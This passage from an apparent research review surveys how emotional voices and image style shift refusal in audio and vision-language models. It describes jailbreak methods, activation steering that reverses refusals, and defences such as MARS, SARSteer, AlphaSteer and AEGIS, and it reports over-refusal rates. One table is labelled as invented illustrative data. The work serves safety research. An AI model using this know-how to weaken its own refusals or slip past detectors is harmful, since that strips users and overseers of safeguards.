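If G is 4 for the calm version, 1 for the panicked one and 2.65 after patching, the recovery is 55 percent. A panicked recording is usually shorter than a calm one, so the audio positions in the two runs don't line up. The fixed template tokens after the recording do line up, and the model chooses its first word at the last of these tokens. The next table shows invented results for patching that position in a 28-layer model.

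| Layer | Recovery from restoring the whole activation | Recovery from restoring the refusal component |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 0% |
| 14 | 30% | 20% |
| 18 | 70% | 55% |
| 22 | 90% | 50% |
| 27 | 100% | 15% |

Restoring the whole activation at the final layer always recovers G completely, because G depends only on that vector. The layers where recovery rises are more informative. In this example, most of the effect of panic reaches the last position between layers 8 and 18, and most of the effect present by layer 18 lies along the refusal direction. If restoring the refusal component recovered only 5 percent at every layer, panic would have to lower G in some other way, perhaps through another direction in the refusal cone or through the tone of the opening words.

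Real models may need patches over a wide range of layers. In Qwen2-Audio, Glazer and colleagues looked for attention heads whose attention from the last prompt token to the audio best predicted whether the model would answer a question about the recording correctly. The top 20 heads are spread across nine layers between layers 14 and 26. If information about vocal emotion passes through similarly spread heads, it could reach the last position at several layers, and a patch at one early layer would miss what arrives later.

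The experiment also needs enough requests to estimate the interaction precisely. For refusal rates near 50 percent, the 95 percent interval around the interaction would be about plus or minus 20 points with 95 requests in each cell, and about plus or minus 9 points with 500. Pairing could narrow these intervals. Measuring G takes fewer requests because G isn't limited to yes or no. But judges would still have to read full answers in all four cells, because a lower G doesn't always change what a model writes.

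## Image style and emotional content in vision-language models

An image version of the experiment that crosses emotion with harm would change only the picture's style or mood, keeping its subject and the request the same. A picture can also affect refusal by supplying harmful content, or simply by adding a second type of input. Most studies of refusal in vision-language models, which accept images along with text, concern these two effects. Other studies measure how these models represent emotion in pictures, but their main experiments neither projected those representations onto a refusal direction nor counted refusals as a picture's mood changed.

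### Harmful content in the words or in the picture

D'Incà and colleagues tested five models on HADES, a collection of harmful images paired with written instructions. With openly harmful instructions, Qwen3-VL refused 94.7 percent of the requests and Gemma 3 refused 85.7 percent. The rates fell to 62.0 and 17.9 percent when the wording was neutral and only the image conveyed the harm. These models' refusals evidently depend heavily on harmful words.

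*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a matching difference inside two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B. It paired the same unsafe image with an openly harmful request and with a mildly worded one with the same intent. In a middle layer, the two versions were close together on an axis for general meaning but clearly apart on the refusal axis.

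Refusal also depends on the form of the answer requested. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested five models on 15,401 harmful questions about images, asking for each answer once as text and once as a point or box on the image. On requests involving direct harm, the models refused an average of 62.9 percent of the time when asked for text and 19.4 percent when asked for a location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap on these requests, refusing 93.6 percent of the time for text and 74.1 percent for locations.

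A test of image style therefore has to hold constant the wording, the harmful content and the form of the answer. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) comes close. It always uses the prompt "Describe the image", includes a written instruction in each image, and tests whether the model behaves consistently across slightly altered versions of the image. Researchers who restyle such images would need to check that the instruction stays legible.

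### Emotion in image encoders

Many vision-language models encode images with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, or a similar network. *Representation Engineering* (2023) looked for emotion in CLIP using drawings of one cartoon character. For each of six emotions, it used 512 images to find a direction separating that emotion from a neutral expression, then tested it on 128 others. Accuracy ranged from 60.9 percent for disgust to 74.2 percent for happiness. These figures are somewhat too high because they come from the best of 12 layers. If half the test images were neutral, guessing would give 50 percent, so disgust was barely detectable.

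Classifiers trained for the task perform better with the same encoder. *On the use of Vision-Language models for Visual Sentiment Analysis* (2023) trained two kinds of classifier on CLIP's output vectors, using a large collection of pictures labelled by emotion. Both outperformed earlier systems at distinguishing fine-grained emotions and did better on unfamiliar datasets. *Learning Emotion Representations from Verbal and Nonverbal Communication* (2023), however, found that general models for video and text did poorly at recognising people's emotions. Its tasks were harder, and one had 26 emotion categories. None of the three studies changed a picture's artistic style while keeping its subject the same.

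### Following a picture's mood to the end of the prompt

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, came closest to a matched comparison. They started with emotional pictures and used Google's image editor to make neutral versions, aiming to preserve everything else. They then gave each version to Qwen3-VL-4B with the same text about a neutral event. For each pair, they calculated

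s = h(emotional picture) − h(neutral picture)

at the last position of the prompt, where researchers usually measure the refusal direction. They averaged these differences over 250 pairs covering four emotions, leaving out pairs in which the model's answer didn't express the intended emotion. Adding the average back had the largest effect on the tone of the answers in layers 16 to 22 of 36, with a peak at layer 19.

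To find out how an image's mood reaches the answer, the researchers replaced activations from the neutral run with activations from the emotional one. In layers 0 to 7, replacing the image positions had the most effect and made the answer express the right emotion 15.0 percent more often. In layers 8 to 18, the text of the query had the most effect (16.2 percent), and from layer 19 it was the last position, where the answer begins (17.3 percent). The mood seems to pass from the image to the query and then to the last position.

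This goes further than the evidence on voices, because the voice studies that examined the last position had asked the model about the speaker's tone. Zhang and colleagues' text described only neutral events, although the task was still to describe emotion. The mood may carry forward less strongly when the prompt is a harmful request. The averaged difference at layer 19 is already the vector that researchers would need to project onto a refusal direction.

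### Emotion vectors from pictures and from text

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They used three sets of stories, two collections of photographed faces, a set of synthetic portraits and a set of synthetic scenes meant to evoke an emotion. For pictures, they averaged the activations over all image positions about two thirds of the way through the language model. They then subtracted the mean of the six emotions and removed the main directions of variation among neutral inputs.

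Vectors for the same emotion from text and from pictures had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, but they had almost the same effect in a steering test. The researchers showed Qwen3-VL held-out photographs of faces and added an emotion vector at every image position. A vector from pictures raised the log-probability of the matching emotion word by 4.96, making the word about 140 times as probable. A vector from stories raised it by 4.77, and a random vector by 0.19. Steering changed the model's emotion label for 47 percent of the faces but its gender label for only 2 percent, so the vectors didn't simply disrupt its vision. However, the added vectors were very large, at half the length of a typical activation. At a fifth of that length, the increase was 1.66, making the word about five times as probable.

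The study's closest measure to refusal was a question about whether a picture seems safe or dangerous. Steering Qwen3-VL toward anger or fear moved its answer toward "dangerous", and steering it toward happiness moved its answer toward "safe". If the model used this judgment to decide whether to refuse, a frightening picture would make it more cautious. In Qian and Li's test, by contrast, a panicked voice made Qwen2-Audio less cautious. The safety judgment may not affect refusal, though, because a dangerous-looking scene can accompany a harmless request, and Zhao and colleagues showed that judging harm and refusing are partly separate in text models.

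Arousal is as hard to identify in pictures as it was in text. The researchers compared the two main directions of variation among the six vectors with people's ratings of the emotions. Averaged over the three models, the correlation for valence ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 depending on the source of the stimuli. The correlation for arousal ranged from 0.22 for synthetic portraits to 0.89 for one collection of photographs. With only six emotions, a correlation below about 0.81 could easily be chance. Anyone running an experiment on "high-arousal images" would therefore need to check the arousal axis on several kinds of picture.

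The results also suggest that these models represent a face's expression and a scene's mood in only partly the same way. Vectors from one collection of photographed faces had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.68 with those from synthetic portraits, but only 0.30 to 0.44 with those from synthetic scenes.

### How adding an image shifts the refusal signal

To measure the effect of the image format itself, researchers can compare a picture with a written description of it. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, define the safety-relevant shift as

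Δ(x) = [f(x) − f(x̃)] · d / ‖d‖

Here x is the request with its image, x̃ is the same request with an exact description in place of the image, and f is the activation at the last position. The vector d is the average activation for harmless text prompts minus the average for harmful ones, so it points the opposite way from the refusal direction used elsewhere. A positive Δ means that the image moved the activation toward compliance. For example, if the projection onto the usual refusal direction is 6 with the description and 4 with the image, Δ is +2.

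Exact descriptions of images are hard to get. A caption such as "a man holding a knife in a kitchen" leaves out stylistic details such as dim light and an unusual angle. The measured shift then combines the effect of the image format with the effect of everything the caption omitted. To measure the effect of style alone, x̃ should be a plainer version of the same picture.

Jiang and colleagues avoid captions because captions take time to write and lose details that an attack may depend on. Instead, they multiply each image vector by a weight between 0 and 1 and search for the weights that move the request furthest toward refusal. The distance the request moves is the reversal safety-relevant shift. It can't be negative, since leaving all weights at 1 gives a shift of zero, so a moderate value is hard to interpret without a comparison group. The shift was much larger for 100 jailbreak requests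 from HADES than for 100 ordinary questions about images. Jiang and colleagues' defence applies such weights while limiting how far the activation moves overall, and drops image vectors whose weights become very small.

D'Incà and colleagues found that even safe images had a large projection toward refusal in Gemma 3. This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' account, in which images move harmful requests toward compliance, but the two papers used different baselines. Jiang and colleagues compared an image with text of the same meaning, while D'Incà and colleagues measured the raw projection of image activations, which can be large even if matching text would project further. In both accounts, the image format makes harmful and harmless requests harder to distinguish along the refusal direction.

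*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* also reports that after researchers counteracted the shift, later layers could again recognise and refuse harmful inputs. The ReGap method uses the strength of this recovery to set the amount of correction for each input. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* introduces a dataset designed to separate the meaning of a request from the type of input that carries it. Small trained adapters that adjust the strength of a shared refusal vector raised refusals of harmful inputs from 69.9 to 91.2 percent.

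### Correcting the shift with MARS

D'Incà and colleagues used their findings to develop Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), a method that needs no harmful images and no training. They fitted a refusal direction u at each layer on text alone, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. The evidence that such directions transfer to speech is mixed.

MARS first re-centres each activation h by subtracting the offset that images share, which it estimates from 128 randomly coloured images. It then projects the result, h(c), onto u. If the projection is zero or negative, MARS leaves the activation alone. If the projection is positive, MARS pushes the activation toward refusal. The strength of the push depends on r, the distance from h(c) to the nearer of two averages, one for text prompts the model accepted and one for those it refused. With p for the projection, the steering vector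 is s = p u, and the method scales it by r/p:

h′ = h + (r/p) p u = h + r u

The projection cancels out, so an image that barely projects toward refusal gets the same push as one that projects strongly, provided both are equally far from the nearer average. D'Incà and colleagues describe r as the radius of a region in which steering is safe. This radius limits the distance moved, but the push goes along u rather than toward either average, so the result can still lie far from any activation that text produced.

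MARS chooses one layer per model by adding three text-based scores. The first measures whether the refusal direction stays the same on new prompts, the second how well distance to the two averages separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the third how far harmless prompts lie from the boundary. The chosen layers were between 22 and 26. Steering every layer instead eliminated almost all refusals of unsafe images in Gemma 3 and Molmo2, and roughly halved InternVL 3.5's score on an exam-style benchmark.

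The table shows refusal rates before and after MARS. For the first two measures, the models wrote captions for safe and unsafe images. The HADES column uses the neutral wording, and the videos are unsafe but have harmless-sounding prompts.

| Model | Safe images | Unsafe images | Balanced refusal score | HADES | Unsafe videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3% | 18.2 → 43.3% | 0.59 → 0.71 | 17.9 → 59.2% | – |
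| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3% | 0.2 → 68.1% | 0.50 → 0.80 | 17.2 → 95.8% | 28.8 → 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3% | 11.2 → 70.4% | 0.55 → 0.80 | 16.7 → 88.3% | 4.7 → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2% | 14.2 → 78.5% | 0.57 → 0.88 | 62.0 → 98.3% | 28.8 → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6% | 22.9 → 51.1% | 0.61 → 0.75 | 65.3 → 99.5% | 26.2 → 78.2% |

The gains are large almost everywhere except for InternVL 3.5 on videos. MARS also raised refusals of unsafe images by about 28 points in LLaVA 1.5, an older model with weak safety training that had refused only about a third of the harmful text prompts. A competing method trained on harmful images made Gemma 3 refuse 90.0 percent of unsafe images but also 71.1 percent of safe ones, for a balanced refusal score of 0.59.

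Much of the method's precision comes from re-centring. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2 percent of safe images and InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9 percent. Re-centring with eight coloured images worked nearly as well as with 128, which suggests that the offset varies little between images.

Some over-refusal remains, and captions may understate it. After steering, Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6 percent of safe images, but its accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with pictures, fell from 50.8 to 38.2 percent. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to modest over-refusal. If they are right, the model must have refused at least an eighth of the exam questions; otherwise, steering damaged its abilities. The video results cover only unsafe videos, so they don't show how often MARS would refuse harmless ones. In InternVL 3.5, the refusal rate on HADES was 88.3 percent, but a safety classifier approved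 only 79.8 percent of the answers, so at least 8 percent contained a refusal phrase and were still classified as unsafe.

### Declining to answer while the image still matters

A refusal could also mean that the model is failing to use the image. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, tested this by asking harmless questions about images twice, once normally and once with an instruction to abstain when unsure. On VQA-v2, a set of open questions about photographs, the instruction raised the abstention rate from 0 to 32 percent for Qwen3-VL, from 0 to 13 percent for LLaVA-v1.6 and from 7 to 44 percent for Phi-3-Vision.

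The researchers measured the influence of the image at each layer as

V = z(original image) − z(corrupted image)

where z is the logit of the first token the model wrote for the original image. The influence persisted when models abstained, and Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the visual evidence was still available. But in an abstention, that first token is usually the start of a phrase such as "Not visible". The measure shows that the picture affected the decision to abstain, which doesn't mean the model had the right answer.

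Their intervention is better evidence. They computed a direction from the difference between questions the model abstained on and those it answered, then subtracted it while the model ran. On VQA-v2, Qwen3-VL's abstentions fell from 32 to 9 percent and its correct answers rose from 63 to 81 percent, while wrong answers rose only from 5 to 10 percent. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, abstentions fell from 56 to 1 percent. Correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, which is no better than guessing yes or no, so many of those abstentions may have been justified.

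Subtracting the direction had the most effect in later layers. Abstained and answered questions separated clearly along it in Qwen3-VL but largely overlapped in Phi-3-Vision, although subtracting it still worked in that model. A small projection shift after a change of image style would therefore mean less in some models than in others. These abstentions also follow an instruction, so they may not work like refusals that come from safety training.

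### Refusal that developers can configure

In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on model that makes a vision-language model refuse questions outside a chosen subject. To get a strong refusal vector even from models with little safety training, they appended a refusal such as "Sorry," to each out-of-scope question and subtracted the average activation without the refusal from the average with it. The vector must therefore partly reflect the added word, not only a decision to refuse.

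When applied to all questions, the method raised refusals to 95.0 percent for out-of-scope questions and 97.0 percent for in-scope ones. The researchers then added a gate trained to leave in-scope activations unchanged, which cut in-scope refusals to 0.5 percent without reducing out-of-scope refusals. They also found that steering at text positions can overwhelm the image's influence, so they trained the add-on to match a shift computed from images alone. Scope here depends on subject matter. The same design could in principle make refusal depend on an image's style, but developers usually need refusal to stay the same across styles.

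### Could the same correction work for style?

A simple way to think about the problem is to split an image's projection on the refusal direction into parts:

projection = content + image offset + style offset + interaction

The interaction is the effect that style has on harmful pictures but not on harmless ones. MARS removes the image offset, which is roughly constant. It probably leaves the style offset, because it subtracts an average over random colours, which has no particular mood or style. A style correction would instead subtract the average difference between restyled and plain versions of harmless pictures.

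Before building one, researchers would have to show that style moves the projection when the request and the subject stay the same, and that refusals change with it. They could start with Zhang and colleagues' picture pairs, because projecting the differences within those pairs onto a text-fitted refusal direction requires no new images. JailbreakV-28K, an attack collection that Jiang and colleagues used, includes style images, natural photographs, random noise and blank images. These also differ in what they depict, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of style.

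The shift would also have to be similar for harmful and harmless pictures. Suppose harmful pictures project to 6 on average and harmless ones to 1, and a cartoon style lowers both by 2. Adding 2 to every cartoon restores both averages. If the style lowers only the harmful ones, the same correction restores their average but raises the harmless average to 3, which could cause over-refusal.

A correction derived from one kind of picture may not work on another. If two offsets have the same length and a cosine similarity below 0.5, subtracting one to cancel the other leaves a larger error than making no correction. For fear, among other emotions, the vectors that Xing and colleagues extracted from faces and from scenes have a similarity below 0.5. Only the component along the refusal direction matters for this purpose, and it might transfer better, but this would need to be measured.

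A picture's mood can also be legitimate evidence of harm. Unsafe pictures probably look grimmer than safe ones on average, and fear made Qwen3-VL judge pictures to be more dangerous. Removing the effect of a grim mood could therefore make a model worse at recognising harmful pictures. A fair test would include grim pictures of harmless things and cheerful pictures of harmful ones.

Style could even matter more in a model that uses MARS than in one that doesn't, because MARS applies its full push as soon as the centred projection is above zero, so a small style shift near that threshold could switch the push on or off. A system would also have to detect an image's style before it could apply the right correction, whereas the input's modality is always known.

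## Restoring refusals by steering, and deciding when to steer

MARS restores refusals of harmful images by pushing activations toward refusal. To do the same for speech, a developer needs a vector that makes the model refuse and a way to avoid refusing harmless requests. Researchers have built several such systems since 2025, but mostly to defend against other kinds of attack. Hardly any of their tests include harmful requests spoken in an emotional voice.

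### A refusal vector from an appended sentence

Lin and colleagues' method, SARSteer, takes its vector from a written refusal. They ran 100 harmful spoken requests through a model, each with a written instruction to answer the question in the recording. They then ran the same requests again with "I cannot assist with that" added to the instruction. At each layer, they calculated

v = mean activation with the refusal added − mean activation without it

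at the last position. The recordings are the same in both averages, so v can't reflect acoustic differences between harmful and harmless clips. It does partly reflect the presence of the extra sentence.

Adding v could also make the model refuse harmless requests. To prevent this, the researchers rewrote each harmful request as a similar harmless one, for example by replacing a question about faking a bank statement with one about obtaining an official one. They used principal component analysis to find the ten directions along which activations for the harmless requests vary most, and removed those directions from v:

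v⊥ = v − UUᵀv

The columns of U are the ten directions. In a two-dimensional example where harmless activations vary mainly along (1, 0), a refusal vector of (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

While the model writes its answer, SARSteer adds 0.1 times v⊥ to the activations at each layer and each generated token.

Lin and colleagues tested this on Figstep-audio, a spoken version of a test set first made for images, using 250 harmful requests and their 250 harmless counterparts. In Qwen2-Audio, attack success, the share of harmful requests that drew real help according to an automatic judge, fell from 51.60 to 10.80 percent. The balanced refusal score, which they give as a percentage, rose from 70.20 to 79.95. The original model refused 62.0 percent of the harmful requests and 21.6 percent of the harmless ones, so its score was

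½ (1 + 0.620 − 0.216) = 0.702

After steering, the gap between the two refusal rates was 59.9 points instead of 40.4. (With 250 requests of each kind, the score can only change in steps of 0.2, so 79.95 is probably a slight misprint. Five runs with different random seeds averaged 78.83.)

The refusal rates come from matching answers against a list of phrases that includes "avoid" and "It's important to note", so a helpful answer about how to avoid bank fees would count as a refusal. The original model's refusal and attack success rates add up to 113.6 percent, so at least 13.6 percent of its answers to harmful requests counted as both refusals and successful attacks.

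In a check of 500 answers, people disagreed with the judge on 46, and in 43 of those the judge had flagged a safe answer as harmful. These answers began with a refusal, then discussed the danger or suggested legal alternatives. Lin and colleagues conclude that they have, if anything, underestimated SARSteer's benefit. But if most of these errors fell among unsteered answers, the true benefit would be smaller than reported.

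### Can researchers steer audio activations?

Lin and colleagues chose a written refusal because two vectors derived from contrasts between recordings had failed. Based on those failures, they claim that speech activations are unsuitable for safety steering. The table shows attack success on Figstep-audio with each vector.

| Model | No steering | Harmless minus harmful | Refused minus answered | SARSteer |
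|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| Voxtral Mini | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, base version | 62.8% | 45.6% | 46.4% | 15.2% |

One of the failed vectors is the average activation for harmless requests minus the average for harmful ones. This is the reverse of Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, so adding it should make a model refuse less. Adding it raised attack success in all five models trained to follow instructions, and almost ninefold in Qwen3-Omni. This suggests that audio activations respond to steering as the standard account predicts, rather than resisting it. Subtracting the vector would have been the natural way to restore refusals.

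The base version of Qwen2-Audio is an exception, but it isn't a good test. Its balanced refusal score was 48.6 before steering, so it hardly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

This doesn't explain why the other vector failed. That vector is the average for harmful requests that the model refused minus the average for those it answered, so adding it should have increased refusals. Instead, attack success rose in four of the five instruction-trained models. The vector may have been unreliable in Qwen3-Omni, which answers so few harmful requests that the average for answered ones would come from only a handful of clips. But Qwen2-Audio answers about half of them, and the vector failed worst in that model. The refused and answered requests might also differ in topic, in which case the vector would partly reflect topic, but it isn't obvious why that would weaken refusal so much.

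Lin and colleagues' own explanation is that harmful and harmless speech are too far apart inside the model. In a two-dimensional plot of Qwen2-Audio's activations, the two kinds of speech were separate at every layer, while the two kinds of written requests overlapped in early layers. Centered kernel alignment, a measure of similarity, was 0.06 between harmful and harmless speech and 0.67 between harmful and harmless text. But this measure subtracts each group's average before comparing the groups, so it ignores the difference between averages that steering uses. Neither a low value nor a clear separation in a plot shows that this difference is a poor steering vector.

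Foo and Lee's experiments on Qwen2.5-Omni are more direct evidence, since a direction fitted on audio could both raise and lower G, but they didn't test Qwen2-Audio. SARSteer's success also shows that activations can be steered while a model answers a spoken request. The open question is which contrast produces the best vector.

### The same push for every request

SARSteer adds the same vector whether a request is harmful or not. Lin and colleagues argue that harmless requests are still safe from it, because their activations lie mostly along the directions removed from v. For a small push, the change in the refusal margin is roughly

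ΔG ≈ α (g · v⊥)

where α is the steering strength and g, the gradient, shows how sensitive G is to a change along each direction. The argument assumes that g, too, lies along the removed directions when a request is harmless. The position of an activation doesn't guarantee that.

In a check on individual requests, activations for harmful requests extended further along v⊥ than those for harmless ones, with averages of −552 and −651 respectively. These averages describe the activations before steering, so they also don't measure how much steering changed the answers.

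The researchers also report that an alternative to principal component analysis reduced harmful answers much less than principal component analysis did. But the alternative's formula subtracts a multiple of v from v itself, which can change only v's strength or sign. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how best to protect harmless requests.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral Mini, SARSteer nevertheless kept refusals of the harmless requests at 1.6 percent or lower, whereas a defensive prompt called AdaShield raised them to about 55 percent. Safety also improved less in these models. In Qwen3-Omni, attacks succeeded on five fewer requests out of 250. The balanced refusal score dropped from 95.3 to 94.0 in Qwen3-Omni and from 71.4 to 69.2 in Voxtral Mini.

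An independent test found much more over-refusal. Liao and colleagues refitted SARSteer on their own data and applied it to Qwen2-Audio. Unsafe answers fell on all three of their jailbreak benchmarks, but refusals of harmless questions from a spoken version of XSTest rose from 36.8 to 78.4 percent. Liao and colleagues were comparing SARSteer with their own method, so they may not have tuned SARSteer as carefully. The test questions could also explain the difference, because Lin and colleagues' harmless questions came from the same rewriting process as the questions used to choose which directions to remove, while XSTest's did not.

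An emotional voice would also differ from the data used to fit SARSteer. Lin and colleagues tested 50 clips with added laughter, and Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to two of them without steering and none with it. They concluded that natural speech characteristics have little to do with safety. But a difference of two could easily be chance, and laughter is very different from panic. The model also refused nearly all of these requests without steering, so SARSteer had very few refusals to restore.

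### Making the push depend on the request

AlphaSteer removes harmless directions from the activation that determines the push, whereas SARSteer removes them from the push itself. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the fixed vector with one calculated from each activation h:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix. For harmless requests, Δh should be close to zero, and for harmful ones it should be close to a refusal vector r.

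To get the first property, the researchers collected activations from many harmless prompts and looked for their null space, the set of directions in which those activations have no component. A matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in this space. They then used regression to fit a second matrix, M, so that MPh is as close as possible to r on harmful prompts. The final matrix is Δ = MP.

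Suppose harmless activations lie along (1, 0), a typical harmful activation is (3, 2) and the refusal vector is (1, 2). P discards the first coordinate, which turns the harmful activation into (0, 2), and M maps this to (1, 2). A harmless activation of (5, 0) becomes (0, 0), so steering doesn't change it.

A large and varied set of prompts has some component in almost every direction, so an exact null space may not exist. The researchers therefore treat the directions with the smallest components as the null space. They tested the method on written requests, using seven kinds of jailbreak and XSTest's harmless questions.

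| Model and method | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| With a fixed refusal vector | 100% | 4.0% |
| With AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 97.2% |
| With a fixed refusal vector | 100% | 71.6% |
| With AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 82.0% |
| With a fixed refusal vector | 99.4% | 6.0% |
| With AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% |

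AlphaSteer kept nearly all the safety of the fixed vector, with a small increase in refusals of harmless questions. Math accuracy improved or stayed within two points of the original models' accuracy.

Sheng and colleagues tested only text models, not speech models. The constraint protects harmless requests only if they resemble the ones used to find the null space. In the example above, panic might move a harmless activation from (3, 0) to (3, 1). P would then reduce this to (0, 1), and the caller's request would get half the push meant for a harmful one. Adding harmless emotional speech to the fitting data would remove that direction from the null space. It would also leave fewer directions for recognising harm, and if panic and harm shared a direction, AlphaSteer could no longer use it.

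### Repairing the activations or the sound

If researchers know what a model's activations should have been, they can restore those activations instead of pushing the model toward refusal. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) did this for attacks that add optimised, barely perceptible noise to a recording. They compared each neuron's activations on clean and noisy versions of the same clip and selected the neurons most sensitive to the noise. During an attack, they replaced those neurons' activations with the clean ones, using activation patching as a defence instead of an experiment.

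Without a defence, Qwen2-Audio gave a safe answer to 20.5 percent of the attacked clips. Patching raised this to up to 99 percent. Patching 5 percent of the neurons in the language model left the quality of ordinary answers almost unchanged (6.80 out of 10, against 6.77) but raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.64 to 3.15 percent.

The safety and quality figures come from different systems. To measure safety, the researchers patched in activations from the true clean recording, which a deployed system wouldn't have. To measure quality, they used a denoised copy. The practical version may still be safe, because denoising the input without patching produced safe answers 99.2 percent of the time. But the researchers counted irrelevant or meaningless answers as safe. The method also triples the computation needed to run the model.

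The main experiments don't include emotional speech, and the method doesn't transfer to it easily. A denoiser can remove hiss from a panicked recording but not the panic, which is part of the voice. The system would need a calm version of the same request, perhaps from a speech synthesiser reading a transcript. But it could then check that version for harm directly, which might make patching unnecessary.

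Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, instead add a fixed disturbance to every recording before the model processes it. They optimised the disturbance on 50 harmful clips under three attacks so that the model would give a safe answer. To keep speech intelligible, they changed only 48 of the spectrogram's 128 frequency bands, choosing those with the highest values of

s = sensitivity of safe answers / sensitivity of speech recognition

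ALMGuard reduced the average success rate of three attacks that alter the sound itself from 50.4 to 4.8 percent across four models. It was less effective against three attacks that work through wording or context, whose average success rate fell from 32.9 to 24.4 percent. When Liao and colleagues retested ALMGuard on Qwen2-Audio, it didn't reduce unsafe answers on any of the three benchmarks, even though one of them includes altered audio.

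Jin and colleagues didn't include emotion among their six attacks, so it's unclear whether ALMGuard would help with a panicked voice. Panic does change the sound, but a panicked voice isn't optimised noise. The choice of frequency bands also creates a risk, because a band that matters little for recognising words may still help convey emotion. Disturbing that band could make a model less able to detect that a caller is distressed.

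### When a model reasons before it answers

Steering can also fail because a model has already written out its reasons for refusing or helping. *Beyond a Single Direction* tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a text-only reasoning model, by steering it away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses.

| Steering | Written reasoning | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| On | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
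| On | None | 70% |
| On | Written again under steering | 94% |
| Off | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning seems to have protected the refusal, and reasoning from the steered run reversed almost half the refusals even with steering off. The main comparison lacks an unsteered run without reasoning, so removing the reasoning may by itself have caused some of the 70 percent. The comparison also covers only one model.

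A defence would steer in the opposite direction, which this experiment didn't test. If the effect is symmetrical, a defence that starts after the reasoning could come too late. The model might already have written that the caller is in danger and needs an immediate answer, and those words would keep influencing the response after steering had corrected the activations. It is safer to steer from the first token of the reasoning and to check complete answers. Phrase lists aren't enough for that check. On 50 hand-labelled answers in the same study, a phrase list identified only 36 percent of the refusals, whereas a safety classifier identified 84 percent.

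### Probes as triggers

A system can leave most harmless requests alone by steering only when a probe detects risk. Liao and colleagues' defence, AEGIS, reads the last prompt position at a middle layer and calculates a risk score g between 0 and 1. If g passes a threshold, small trained adapters change the activations in later layers:

h′ = h + α g B(A(h))

A and B are trained matrices. The system increases α until the model meets a preset criterion for refusal, so a false alarm is likely to end in a refusal.

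The trigger made a large difference in Qwen2-Audio. With adapters that were always on, over-refusal on the spoken XSTest questions rose by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 points for the full system. Both versions reduced unsafe answers to about 2 percent or less on each benchmark.

Across six models and three jailbreak benchmarks, AEGIS lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9 to 0.4 percent when its training included examples from the benchmark being tested, and to 2.6 percent when it did not. Transfer was sometimes weak. In Voxtral Small, unsafe answers on one benchmark left out of training fell only from 22.8 to 13.2 percent. With the full training data, over-refusal rose by an average of 6.3 points. The researchers call this increase marginal, but in Voxtral Small the rate more than tripled, from 3.2 to 10.9 percent. None of the three benchmarks was designed to test emotional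 speech.

Other detectors transfer much less well. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested an adapted version of GradSafe, which detects unsafe prompts from a model's gradients, on five attacks against the vision-language model LLaVA. The area under the ROC curve was 1.00 for one attack and 0.06 for another, so the detector almost always rated the second attack as less dangerous than an ordinary request. The study's own detector stayed near 1.00 on all five.

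Triggers can also fail on harmless inputs that look nothing like the data used to set them. Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with CAST, which steers a model only when its activations are similar enough to those for known harmful prompts. With CAST, the three models answered 76 to 94 percent of XSTest's harmless questions but got every mathematics problem wrong. The researchers attribute the wrong answers to CAST misclassifying the problems as harmful prompts. A good score on a standard over-refusal test therefore wouldn't show that a trigger is safe for panicked callers.

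### What a trigger detects

A trigger for steering may respond to signs of refusal, harm, distress or an unusual recording, and its accuracy on one dataset doesn't show which. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) detects signs of refusal in vision-language models. It applies the logit lens to the last position at each layer and measures how closely the resulting word scores match a list of refusal-related words. It adds up the matches over the layers that best separated six unsafe prompts from six safe ones. It flags a request if the total is high enough, but doesn't steer the model.

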